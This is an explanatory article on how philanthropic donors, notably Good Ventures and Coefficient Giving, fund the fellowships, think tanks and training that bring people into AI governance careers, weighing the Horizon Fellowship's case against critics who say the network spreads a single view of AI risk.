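# How donors and fellowships shape careers in AI governance

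## The donors, the programmes and the jobs

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of designing them. The profession is young, and a few philanthropic donors pay for much of the training that brings people into it and many of their first jobs and research posts, especially in the United States. The best-known donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give mainly on the advice of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

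Donors fund nonprofits that run courses, fellowships and think tanks, and someone who passes through a few of these may end up as a policy adviser in a congressional office or a federal agency. The people who built the programmes think governments badly lack expertise and that the programmes supply it. Some sociologists and AI-ethics scholars think the programmes spread a single view of what is dangerous about AI, and political opponents see a lobbying campaign in disguise. Some people in the field also worry about depending on so few donors.

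### Three ideas

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. An AFP explainer in The Standard (October 2026) traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income. Seventeen people chose the name "effective altruism" in December 2011 while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) defines it as working out, with evidence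 and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then acting on the answer. MacAskill deliberately left out any duty to give. Resources include a person's working life, and MacAskill reckoned that thousands of people had already chosen their careers at least partly on these ideas.

Longtermism is the view that effects on people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. MacAskill coined the word in 2017, according to The Conversation's *Longtermism*. The case for it is that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be vastly more of them than have lived so far, and that some things we do today will predictably make their lives better or worse. In an interview for Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022), MacAskill called influencing the long-term future "a key moral priority of our time". A stronger version holds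 that it is *the* key priority. A donor who holds the weaker view can comfortably divide a budget between malaria and AI, but one who holds the strong view will have trouble justifying the money for malaria.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He reserved the term for dangers that are both global and terminal. A world war with conventional weapons does not qualify, because humanity could rebuild. The paper also ranks the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" comes fourth, behind misused nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Bostrom's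 example is a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

Longtermists have an obvious reason to care about extinction, since it removes every future life at once. Someone who isn't a longtermist but thinks the danger is high this century has reason enough to work on it for the sake of people alive now. The worry about AI in particular owes a lot to a neighbouring movement, the rationalists, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He was already arguing in the 2000s that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone. AFP's explainer in The Standard describes the two movements as sharing many members and ideas.

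### How the ideas reached the money

Tuna was a junior reporter at *The Wall Street Journal* when a friend set her up with Moskovitz in 2009. She left journalism in 2011 to work on giving away the fortune and spent about a year interviewing experts, many of whom told her to fund causes she felt passionate about. According to a late 2025 profile in Forbes India, she ignored this advice, reasoning that most donors come from fairly wealthy and healthy surroundings and would miss the worst problems if they followed their own experience. She settled on three tests: how many people a problem affects, how many others are already working on it, and whether philanthropy can make real progress. Risk from advanced AI did well on the second test because hardly anyone was funding work on it.

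The couple set up a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, but did not build a grantmaking staff around it. Instead, they joined with GiveWell on a research project to find neglected giving opportunities. The project became Open Philanthropy in 2014, according to the Observer (July 2026), and fully independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures still holds the money, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) still does the research and recommends the grants. The largest share of the couple's giving has gone to global health, and AI has never been their main cause, so if they are longtermists at all, they behave like the weaker kind.

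### From the first grants to Coefficient Giving

The AI grants began in 2015. That January the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute invited proposals for about $6 million of that. Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority cause in March, and its staff reviewed the first-round applications with a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that strong proposals would otherwise go unfunded, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The programme funded 37 projects, including a new Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI policy.

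Open Philanthropy described this grant as a chance for early "field-building", which means deliberately creating a profession by funding courses, fellowships, research centres, conferences and jobs. Its staff thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. They made the grant anyway, partly because they did not want rejection to leave talented applicants too demoralised to work on AI safety again. So even the first grant was partly intended to influence people's career choices, whatever the research found.

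Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was one of the 2015 grantees. A year later, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence under him. This was the funder's biggest AI grant until then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory.

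In January 2019 Open Philanthropy turned to policy, recommending $55 million over five years, ten times the Berkeley grant, to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy's write-up of the grant, lists two goals typical of a think tank, assessing technology abroad and briefing policymakers, and a third, preparing staff, students and affiliates "for key roles within the policy community". The staff who recommended the grant worried that a new think tank could draw attention to AI and so bring on heavy regulation, which they thought might be premature and harmful.

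CSET quickly grew to more than 50 full-time staff. Further grants from Open Philanthropy, which CSET describes as its main funder, took its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. It also had a hiring problem, which led to the next institution. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist on the founding team, was helping to recruit. Many applicants knew the technology very well but had never worked in policy, and hiring them felt risky. It was easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that there were very few programmes the technical applicants could go to instead.

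Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate such a programme and paid almost $3 million for its first class in 2022. The programme became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical backgrounds and pays for them to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon soon became a separate nonprofit and took on other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Zwetsloot still runs it, now with Joan Gass as co-executive director, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of donors.

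For most of 2022, the field seemed likely to have a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the movement's most famous supporter, had set up a charitable arm called the FTX Future Fund. Its grants included $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on where to give, according to *INVESTIGATION*, a hostile account of the whole network in the student newspaper The Stanford Review. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the giving stopped, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. People in the field still argue about what the collapse taught them about depending on one donor.

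OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. Within a year AI was constantly in the news and legislators were looking for people who understood it. The main channels into Washington already existed when ChatGPT came out. CSET was almost four years old and Horizon had recruited its first class. Donors had therefore built these channels before the sudden demand, which matters for later arguments about influence, though the channels expanded a good deal afterwards. Horizon added campus talks, career coaching and a careers website in 2023, and by mid-2025 it counted more than 85 fellows and alumni.

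Applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund also suggest growth. The fund is the main vehicle for the giving of Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), one of the outside recommenders who judge applications for the fund, recalls struggling to find worthy applicants in 2021 and finding an abundance in 2024. In 2025 he saw even more good applications, many from organisations that were outgrowing the fund's ability to support them. This is one person's impression, and he says time pressure forced him to rely heavily on rules of thumb, but he did read the applications in all three rounds.

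Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) describes the new name as part of a plan to serve many donors. It had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, and it was turning its programme areas into funds open to any donor with enough money. Alexander Berger is chief executive and Cari Tuna is chair. The change probably affected people hoping to work in AI governance less than it might seem, at least at first, because the two big pooled funds in the announcement are for lead poisoning and economic growth and do not pay for AI policy.

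Donor funding for AI work has kept growing in 2026. In July Coefficient committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that researches how to align AI systems with human interests. By September Coefficient was advertising for people to found AI safety organisations, offering up to $20 million to build one at scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. The next large source may be Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions* expects effective altruism to have an outsized influence on where the new money from the company goes. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder.

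Other philanthropists have different aims in funding work on AI. In 2017, for example, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman put $10 million into a fund for AI ethics and governance that backed research on bias and accountability.

### What the donors pay for

The grants go to a handful of different kinds of institution.

- University centres do research and give it academic standing. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 (it closed in 2024), and Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* also lists the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which is at Cambridge.
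- Think tanks such as CSET and the much older RAND Corporation write for policymakers, and hire people who may later join a government.
- A policy fellowship is a fixed-term post in a government office or think tank, usually with training, and often an outside body pays for it. Horizon's is the main example here.
- Research training programmes pair newcomers with experienced mentors. MATS, which teaches AI safety research, is one that Open Philanthropy has funded.
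- Careers advice comes from groups like 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded to research which careers do the most good and to guide students towards them.

### One career, step by step

Hannah, an invented example, is studying computer science at an American state university. In her second year she joins a student group that meets to discuss effective altruism and the risks of AI. The group costs little to run, and the movement's own donors often provide the money. Open Philanthropy has funded student organisers and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which helps university groups. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes the Centre, which Zachary Robinson heads, as supporting the movement without directing it. Someone in the group suggests 80,000 Hours, whose advice is free to Hannah because donors, chiefly Open Philanthropy,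 have paid for it.

Next she takes an online course. She might pick one from BlueDot Impact, a British nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has also supported, or Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator, which runs from September to May. Applicants to the accelerator submit a short CV and brief answers about their motivation, according to the call that the La Follette School of Public Affairs passed on to students in *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Those who get further may face an interview, a reference check and a small paid work test. Applicants can also attach a funding proposal, so the course may come with a grant.

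Hannah spends the following summer in Washington on a fellowship at GovAI, a research nonprofit that began at Oxford and has long relied on grants from Open Philanthropy. For three months she works on one AI governance project under a supervisor. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) also promises fellows a network of experts and a stronger professional profile. Because she has no policy experience, Hannah may benefit more from these than from the paper she writes.

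Hannah then applies for the Horizon Fellowship. She could have heard of it through the effective altruism movement, whose opportunities board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks. She could also have found it without meeting an effective altruist. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) presented the next round to students as a way into public service, and Rutgers University advertised it as open to everyone from new graduates to senior professionals. Many fellows will therefore have skipped most of Hannah's earlier steps.

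Horizon gives a fellow ten weeks of part-time remote training and helps her find a host. If she spends her first year at a think tank, Horizon pays her salary. In 2023 the base was $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for junior ones. If the think tank is CSET, Open Philanthropy, which funds Horizon, also provides most of the money for the colleagues who supervise her.

For her second year, Hannah moves to a federal agency, probably under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). This 1970 US law lets an agency borrow an employee from a university, a state or local government, or an eligible nonprofit for up to two years, which can be extended by two more. The agency and the employer negotiate who pays, so a donor-funded nonprofit can keep paying the salary of someone who does government work. If she had gone to a senator's office instead, the Senate's own rules on fellows would have applied.

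When the fellowship ends, the agency offers Hannah a permanent job and taxpayers start paying her salary. Horizon plans for this from the beginning. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon keeps fellows' pay well below what technology companies offer, partly to avoid attracting people who would leave once they saw a government salary.

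## The case for donor-funded experts in government

The people who built this route into government argue that Congress and the federal agencies have too few staff who understand AI. When these offices need something explained, the people most ready to explain it work for AI companies. Government pay is too low and hiring too slow to fix this soon, they say, but donors can pay technically trained people to spend a year or two in an office that needs them. They expect many of these people to stay.

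Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that society can't rely on companies alone to govern technologies with wide effects. He argued that government answers to the public but needs independent expertise to do its part. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation written for donors, adds that officials who understand a technology are less likely to regulate it either too much or too little. A donor could therefore accept the argument without believing that AI is especially dangerous.

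### How short of expertise is the government?

Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, hears regularly from congressional staff whose boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. He thinks the shortage is worst among conservatives. His account comes from Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, which also reports that state legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by the summer. (Given its funding from Coefficient Giving, Transformer isn't a neutral witness on this subject.)

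In the United States and Canada, 1.96% of new AI PhDs went into government in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of that year's graduates went into industry. Supporters of the fellowships often say that under 1% go into government, and Founders Pledge still uses that figure, but it is out of date. The share was 0.7% in 2021, its lowest point.

One in fifty is still very few, but the statistic is a weak measure of the gap. It covers only what people do straight after the doctorate, so it misses anyone who spends five years at Google and then joins the Commerce Department, the kind of move the fellowships exist to encourage. Many graduates also couldn't take a federal job, because most federal posts require citizenship and more than half of the people who earned US doctorates in AI software fields in 2024 were not US residents.

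Congress used to have its own technical advisers. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and the office produced about 750 reports for congressional committees. A board of 12 legislators, split evenly between the parties, oversaw its work. The new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich closed the office in 1995 as part of a push for smaller government. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team to take on the old office's mission. The team has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, calls the team "better than nothing".

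### Who explains AI in the meantime

Companies have the means to fill the gap. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. These sums cover every subject the companies lobby on, and they don't show how often legislators followed a company's advice because they had no one else to ask. But companies have a clear financial interest in the advice they give. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but also sells chips, so its view of the rules on chip sales is bound to reflect its revenue.

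The donor-funded programmes also give companies access to policymakers. Horizon recently launched the AI Policy Leadership Network, according to an advert it placed on Mediabistro, and Hammond's think tank co-sponsors it. The network offers senior policymakers dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. This may still be better than a lobbyist's briefing, since the policymakers hear from other people too.

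### Is the obstacle pay or hiring?

Founders Pledge argues that government can't solve the problem alone because it pays technical people much less than companies do and its hiring is slow and hard to navigate. People who run fellowships seem to find the evidence for the hiring problem stronger. Travis Moore founded TechCongress, an older programme that places technologists in congressional offices, after six years working for a Democratic member of the House. When he researched the idea in 2013 and 2014, most people he asked in the technology industry doubted that anyone would give up a high salary to work on Capitol Hill. He reports in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that plenty of people would, because they wanted to work on big problems.

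Zwetsloot also plays down the role of money. He told the Chronicle that Horizon's main role is cultural, because engineers and government hiring managers come from different worlds and often want to work together but don't know how to find each other.

If Moore and Zwetsloot are right, donors mainly provide recruitment, training and introductions, and the salary just supports a fellow while an office decides whether to hire them. Providing these services costs less than matching Silicon Valley's pay, and a government could work on doing so itself.

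### How the Horizon Fellowship works

Horizon's call for its 2027 class, as circulated by Binghamton University, lists three levels. Junior fellows usually have less than three years of full-time experience and no doctorate. Fellows have a doctorate or at least three years of relevant work. Senior fellows, a level Horizon added this year, typically have 12 years or more, including substantial leadership experience. Applicants choose between Congress, the executive branch and think tanks, except junior fellows, who can go only to think tanks. All applicants need to know a technology well, but coursework or serious private study can be enough preparation, and Horizon doesn't ask for policy experience. Past fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers.

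Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. It planned to make most of its offers by the end of November 2026. The remote training runs from January to March and ends with a weekend in Washington. Fellows learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. The previous year's call, posted on Opportunity Desk, also listed "AI and biosecurity policy debates". That part of the training is the most likely to interest anyone who suspects the programme of teaching a point of view.

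The fellows look for host offices in April and May. Each fellow decides which offices to approach, Horizon makes introductions and helps with applications and interviews, and the office decides whether to make an offer. Horizon says that most fellows get more than one offer and that nearly all find a place. Once a fellow is placed, the host directs the work and Horizon pays for it.

Horizon bases its claim to be neutral on this division of labour. It says it takes no policy positions, and Zwetsloot told the Chronicle it turns down donors who want to fund fellows to get particular policies. It also takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs. Still, Horizon selects the pool from which hosts choose.

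For 2027, the base salary is $78,000 for juniors, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for seniors, plus $17,000 towards benefits. The fellows' salary is 24% higher than in 2023. This increase is slightly at odds with Zwetsloot's earlier worry about attracting people who would refuse a government salary afterwards, though it should help recruit mid-career engineers.

In 2026, Horizon also opened a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for experienced people who could start work on AI security in the executive branch almost immediately. The reason given in the notice on Opportunity Desk was that policymakers had identified a shortage of expert staff as the bottleneck.

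### Where the fellows went

Horizon's figures for the size of its fellowship don't quite match. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job advert closing in February 2026, counts more than 80 fellows placed full-time since 2022. The Mediabistro advert, which refers readers to Horizon's review of 2025, gives more than 100 experts placed through the fellowship. The higher total may include people Horizon had selected but who hadn't yet started. Either way, the programme has placed roughly 20 to 25 people a year. The same advert says that Horizon has supported over 1,000 people through events, advice and headhunting, leading to "many dozens" of job moves, so the fellowship accounts for only part of its reach.

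Open Philanthropy published the names and backgrounds of the first class in 2022. Of the 15 fellows, five went into government, three at federal agencies and two in Congress. The other ten went to think tanks. One fellow was a computational astrophysicist who left Nvidia for the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, where he supported the Senate's AI caucus. He is the kind of person the argument describes. But the class also included a nonproliferation lawyer who had worked on projects for the State Department, and a cognitive scientist who had handled congressional relations for the American Psychological Association. People with that experience probably had other ways into policy.

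When asked for highlights of the first year, Zwetsloot mentioned a fellow who helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks. The office was new and might otherwise have struggled to find staff. This is good evidence that fellows are useful, though it does less to show that they supply knowledge of AI.

Horizon has placed fellows with both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a critical article in a conservative outlet, counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This makes it hard to see Horizon as partisan, though it doesn't settle what the fellows believe about AI or whether they influenced their hosts' bills. These fifteen are also a small part of the total, since most Horizon fellows have worked in agencies or think tanks.

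Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time roles in "policy and government", which would presumably include jobs at donor-funded think tanks. Using a stricter measure, TechCongress (2026) reports that 35 of its 130 or so fellows, about a quarter, had become full-time congressional staff by the end of 2025. Moore's figure is two-thirds on a looser definition that includes public service and nonprofits. Horizon's rate might hold up on a strict definition too, but the 90% shouldn't be read as the share of alumni who end up on the public payroll.

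It also doesn't show how many would have gone into policy without Horizon. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all said the programme had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. But they had reason to be grateful to it, and Founders Pledge itself thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with any confidence.

### The precedents the funder studied

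Well before it funded Horizon, Open Philanthropy was looking into whether donors can build a profession. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) examined fields that donors had tried to build, choosing them largely because they resembled AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016.

Muehlhauser looked most closely at bioethics. Until the 1960s, doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, though most of them didn't want to spend much time on it. Heart transplants and a series of scandals then raised questions that theologians and philosophers started working on full-time. Foundations funded places for them to do this work, notably the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics. When government commissions and courts took up medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, these people were the available experts. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that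 answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and many used a textbook written by early Kennedy Institute staff. Muehlhauser estimated that the early funders spent $10 million to $20 million.

The conservative legal movement is closer to a policy fellowship because it trained people who already held public office. Henry Manne, a law professor, raised money to teach economics to judges, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended one of his seminars. Manne also ran a fellowship that paid for economists to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows went on to academic posts. Other conservative efforts did badly until a 1980 report for one of the foundations criticised nearly all of them and donors changed their strategy.

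Muehlhauser mainly concluded that the "obvious" methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work. He also found reasons for caution. Free-market economics spread partly because its policies suited rich businesses that could pay to promote them, so a cause without such backers might not be able to copy its methods. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology stayed tiny, perhaps because their advocates sought publicity before doing much science and were rude about scientists in neighbouring fields. American environmentalism grew mostly on small donations, without much planning.

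These histories are only suggestive. Muehlhauser found many of his candidates in collections of philanthropy's achievements, which will tend to leave out fields that donors funded but that have since been forgotten. He studied most of the candidates quickly and warned that his impressions could be wrong. Open Philanthropy also commissioned historians to study subjects including nuclear nonproliferation and conservative giving to universities.

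The precedents are also somewhat at odds with how Horizon describes itself. Muehlhauser calls the rise of bioethics a transfer of authority from one group to another, and the conservative donors openly wanted to change how judges and law professors thought. Their success is decent evidence that long-term funding can shape policy, but it does little to show that a donor can supply expertise without steering policy. Moore modelled TechCongress on a more modest precedent, a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year.

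### Who else could pay

Kosar broadly approves of privately funded fellowships, but asks why Congress relies on them for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Hiring its own experts would cost little by federal standards. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was spending $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million today. Zach Graves, who has argued for bringing it back, thinks an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million. Kosar says Congress has full power to fund such an office but doesn't seem to want to, partly because voters assume it already has too many staff. Germany has kept its equivalent office, and its parliament had a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's release.

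So the claim that government can't close the gap soon is a claim about political will, though it may still be true. A congressional office that needs help with a bill this spring gets none from an agency that Congress could create but won't. Zwetsloot himself told the Chronicle that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs the expertise permanently in-house. The builders' argument is strongest as a case for a stopgap, so it is fair to ask whether anything permanent is coming.

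There are some signs that the US government is building its own technical expertise. In December 2025 it announced a Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists, who would serve for one to two years from spring 2026 (Euronews, 2025). That is roughly ten times as many people as Horizon had placed in its whole history, though the recruits were to modernise government technology in general, and few of them would be advising on AI law. For AI expertise in particular, the spending package before Congress in January 2026 allowed up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, according to *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). That is less than the $11.8 million that Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023 alone.

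Britain has gone further towards paying for expertise directly by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could compete for technical staff. The state, not a donor, pays those staff, and they don't have to leave after a year or two. The exemption also shows that a government can raise low public pay if it wants experts badly enough.

Another version of the objection accepts private money but wants it to come from more people. Horizon has several donors, but their gifts vary greatly in size. In the year that Good Ventures gave its $11.8 million, the Maurice Amado Foundation gave $10,000, according to the tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Another $6.5 million came in 2022 through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy individuals. The staff-shortage argument doesn't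 require such unequal funding. If offices need experts whom companies don't pay, any independent donor can pay them, and a dozen medium-sized donors would be better than one very large one.

TechCongress, the closest comparison to Horizon, is smaller, with 16 fellows in its 2026 class and 140 placed over roughly its first decade, but it sends all of them to Congress, split equally between the parties. In an evaluation of the program, David Shorr attributed seven in ten placements to the member's committee assignments. That fits the builders' claim that demand comes from offices with technical work to do. It also means that fellows tend to work where the relevant bills are written. Their subjects range well beyond AI. One fellow, placed with the Speaker of the House, worked on expanding broadband and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets.

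The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has been sending scientists to Congress since 1973. Traditionally, scientific societies have sponsored many of the congressional fellows, and federal agencies have paid for their own. In 2023, however, AAAS used money from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google to place a small group of AI fellows in Congress, Politico reported that December. By the reasoning of the people who built donor-funded fellowships, this is the weakest arrangement, because it again gives the companies a role in explaining AI to legislators.

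The alternatives are partly connected to Horizon's donors. Horizon has made grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to filings listed by Cause IQ, and TechCongress and Horizon fellows toured the Capitol together in January 2026. A congressional office that chose a TechCongress fellow over a Horizon fellow might still be getting some of its help indirectly from the same fortune.

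Public money doesn't guarantee independence either. The Tech Force lets experienced employees of participating companies take leave to train and mentor its recruits, and Britain's technology department runs year-long secondments for people from industry. Some Horizon fellows have come straight from big AI companies too. Zwetsloot responds that former employees are often quite critical of the companies they left. Someone on leave is less likely to be critical, because they have a job to go back to.

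## The case that the network spreads one view of AI risk

By the time Hannah starts work in Washington, she has spent several years among people who read the same books and think the worst thing AI could do is kill everyone. Nobody has ordered her to believe this, and she gives her host office her honest opinion, but the office may assume that AI experts in general agree with her. The sociologists and AI-ethics scholars who study the network worry mainly about this. They care more about what a fellow learned on the way to the job than about who pays her salary.

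Their argument is about agenda-setting, or influence over which problems people take up rather than which answers they choose. If many of the new experts in government come through one set of courses, forums and fellowships, legislators will hear a lot about the dangers emphasized there and less about others, even without a conspiracy or bad faith. Jacob Metcalf, who studies AI at the research institute Data & Society, told Justin Hendrix in the 2024 podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. He asked how many other views might get a hearing if they didn't. The sum is close to what Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023, though only some Horizon fellows go to Congress.

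### Communities and cultures

In the early 1990s, the political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share values, ways of judging evidence and a policy aim, and whom governments consult when they are unsure what to do. One of his cases was the scientists who helped persuade governments to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

An "epistemic culture" is the way a group of specialists produces knowledge and decides what counts as established. The term comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, whose book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compares particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists work in huge teams and spend much of their time studying the errors of their own detectors. The biologists work in small laboratories and, when an experiment fails, usually try a variation of it.

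A community in Haas's sense is a set of people with a shared goal, while a culture is a set of working habits. Molecular biologists, for example, share a culture without wanting any particular law. The distinction matters because the critics make two claims that need different evidence. They say that people in AI safety want the same things from policy, and that the field's working habits let weak claims pass.

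### What Ahmed and colleagues studied

In April 2024 Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, and four colleagues published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in the journal First Monday. They ask how people build and maintain AI safety as an epistemic community, which they define by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Their definition leaves out the policy aim in Haas's and adds something close to Knorr Cetina's epistemic cultures. The paper opens with a fictional computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and ends up building language models at a technology company.

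The work began in 2022, when large sums were coming in from Sam Bankman-Fried. Ahmed told Hendrix that as a graduate student at Berkeley she had often met people interested in these ideas. They were close-knit but outside the mainstream, and she expected the new money to change that. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she said the team started with the FTX Future Fund and also looked early on at 80,000 Hours. Some of the fund's grantees were computer science professors who used the money to get out of teaching for a term. She thought they hadn't looked into the ideas behind the funding.

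The team examined four kinds of activity. According to the abstract Princeton CITP posted for a talk by Ahmed, the community sustains itself through community-building and producing knowledge, which strengthen each other.

**Web forums and careers advice.** 80,000 Hours tells people to pick problems that are important, tractable and neglected. Cari Tuna used almost the same tests to choose causes, so a student who follows the advice will tend to arrive at the problems the donors fund. The site's job board lists places to work on them, which by 2024 included Microsoft and the British government as well as the AI companies. Ahmed objects that the advice should have changed because AI safety is no longer neglected. On the forums, people post research without peer review, and others quickly build on it.

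**Forecasting.** People in the community put dates and probabilities on events such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. Ahmed asked what it means to produce knowledge about something so speculative, and what people who expected AGI within three to five years would say if it hadn't arrived by then. AI has advanced quickly since, so their forecasts may prove right. The habit has also spread beyond the forums. Hendrix recalled Senator Chuck Schumer asking each guest at one of his AI meetings for their probability of doom.

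**Research papers.** Much of the technical work is on "alignment", which means getting AI systems to act on human values. Researchers try to find out what those values are, build them into a system and test whether it keeps to them. Ahmed complains that the terms are so vague that it is hard to find measurable signs that anyone has made a system safer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites her study for the point that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. To address this, it would require researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check them.

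A prize competition pays for answers to a question the sponsor has chosen. It can attract people who would never join a forum, and they have to learn the community's terms to compete. Ahmed noticed that outsiders sometimes came to the community for funding. She also describes grant pools of about $20 million at the National Science Foundation, which brought AI safety research into ordinary universities. These grants seem less insular than a prize that insiders judge, since academics compete for them in the usual way.

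Ahmed thinks the ideas then reach the public through the press. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she points to donors who pay for journalists to work in major newsrooms. She also estimates that a fifth of the people on recent TIME lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety, though that estimate is hard to interpret without some idea of what the right share would be.

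Ahmed argues that the community uses think tanks, philanthropies and polling just as they were designed to be used, rather than distorting them. She thinks its quick success shows how fragile they already were.

### How far the study goes

Ahmed and colleagues show how a newcomer can get careers advice, reading, colleagues and funding from organisations that all take the same danger seriously. A qualitative study is a good way to find out how this works, and counting grants wouldn't have revealed it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* calls the study an ethnography, and ethnographers usually aim for this sort of description.

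The study can't show how many people in AI policy came in this way, or whether the experience changed their minds. The team also started from one funder's grants, so it was more likely to find well-connected people than those who worry about AI but have nothing to do with the network. And the paper deliberately leaves out other communities, including AI-ethics researchers, who have their own conferences, shared values and donors, such as Reid Hoffman's fund. The same method might well find an epistemic community there too. The term doesn't imply that a group is wrong, since Haas's ozone scientists were an epistemic community and were right.

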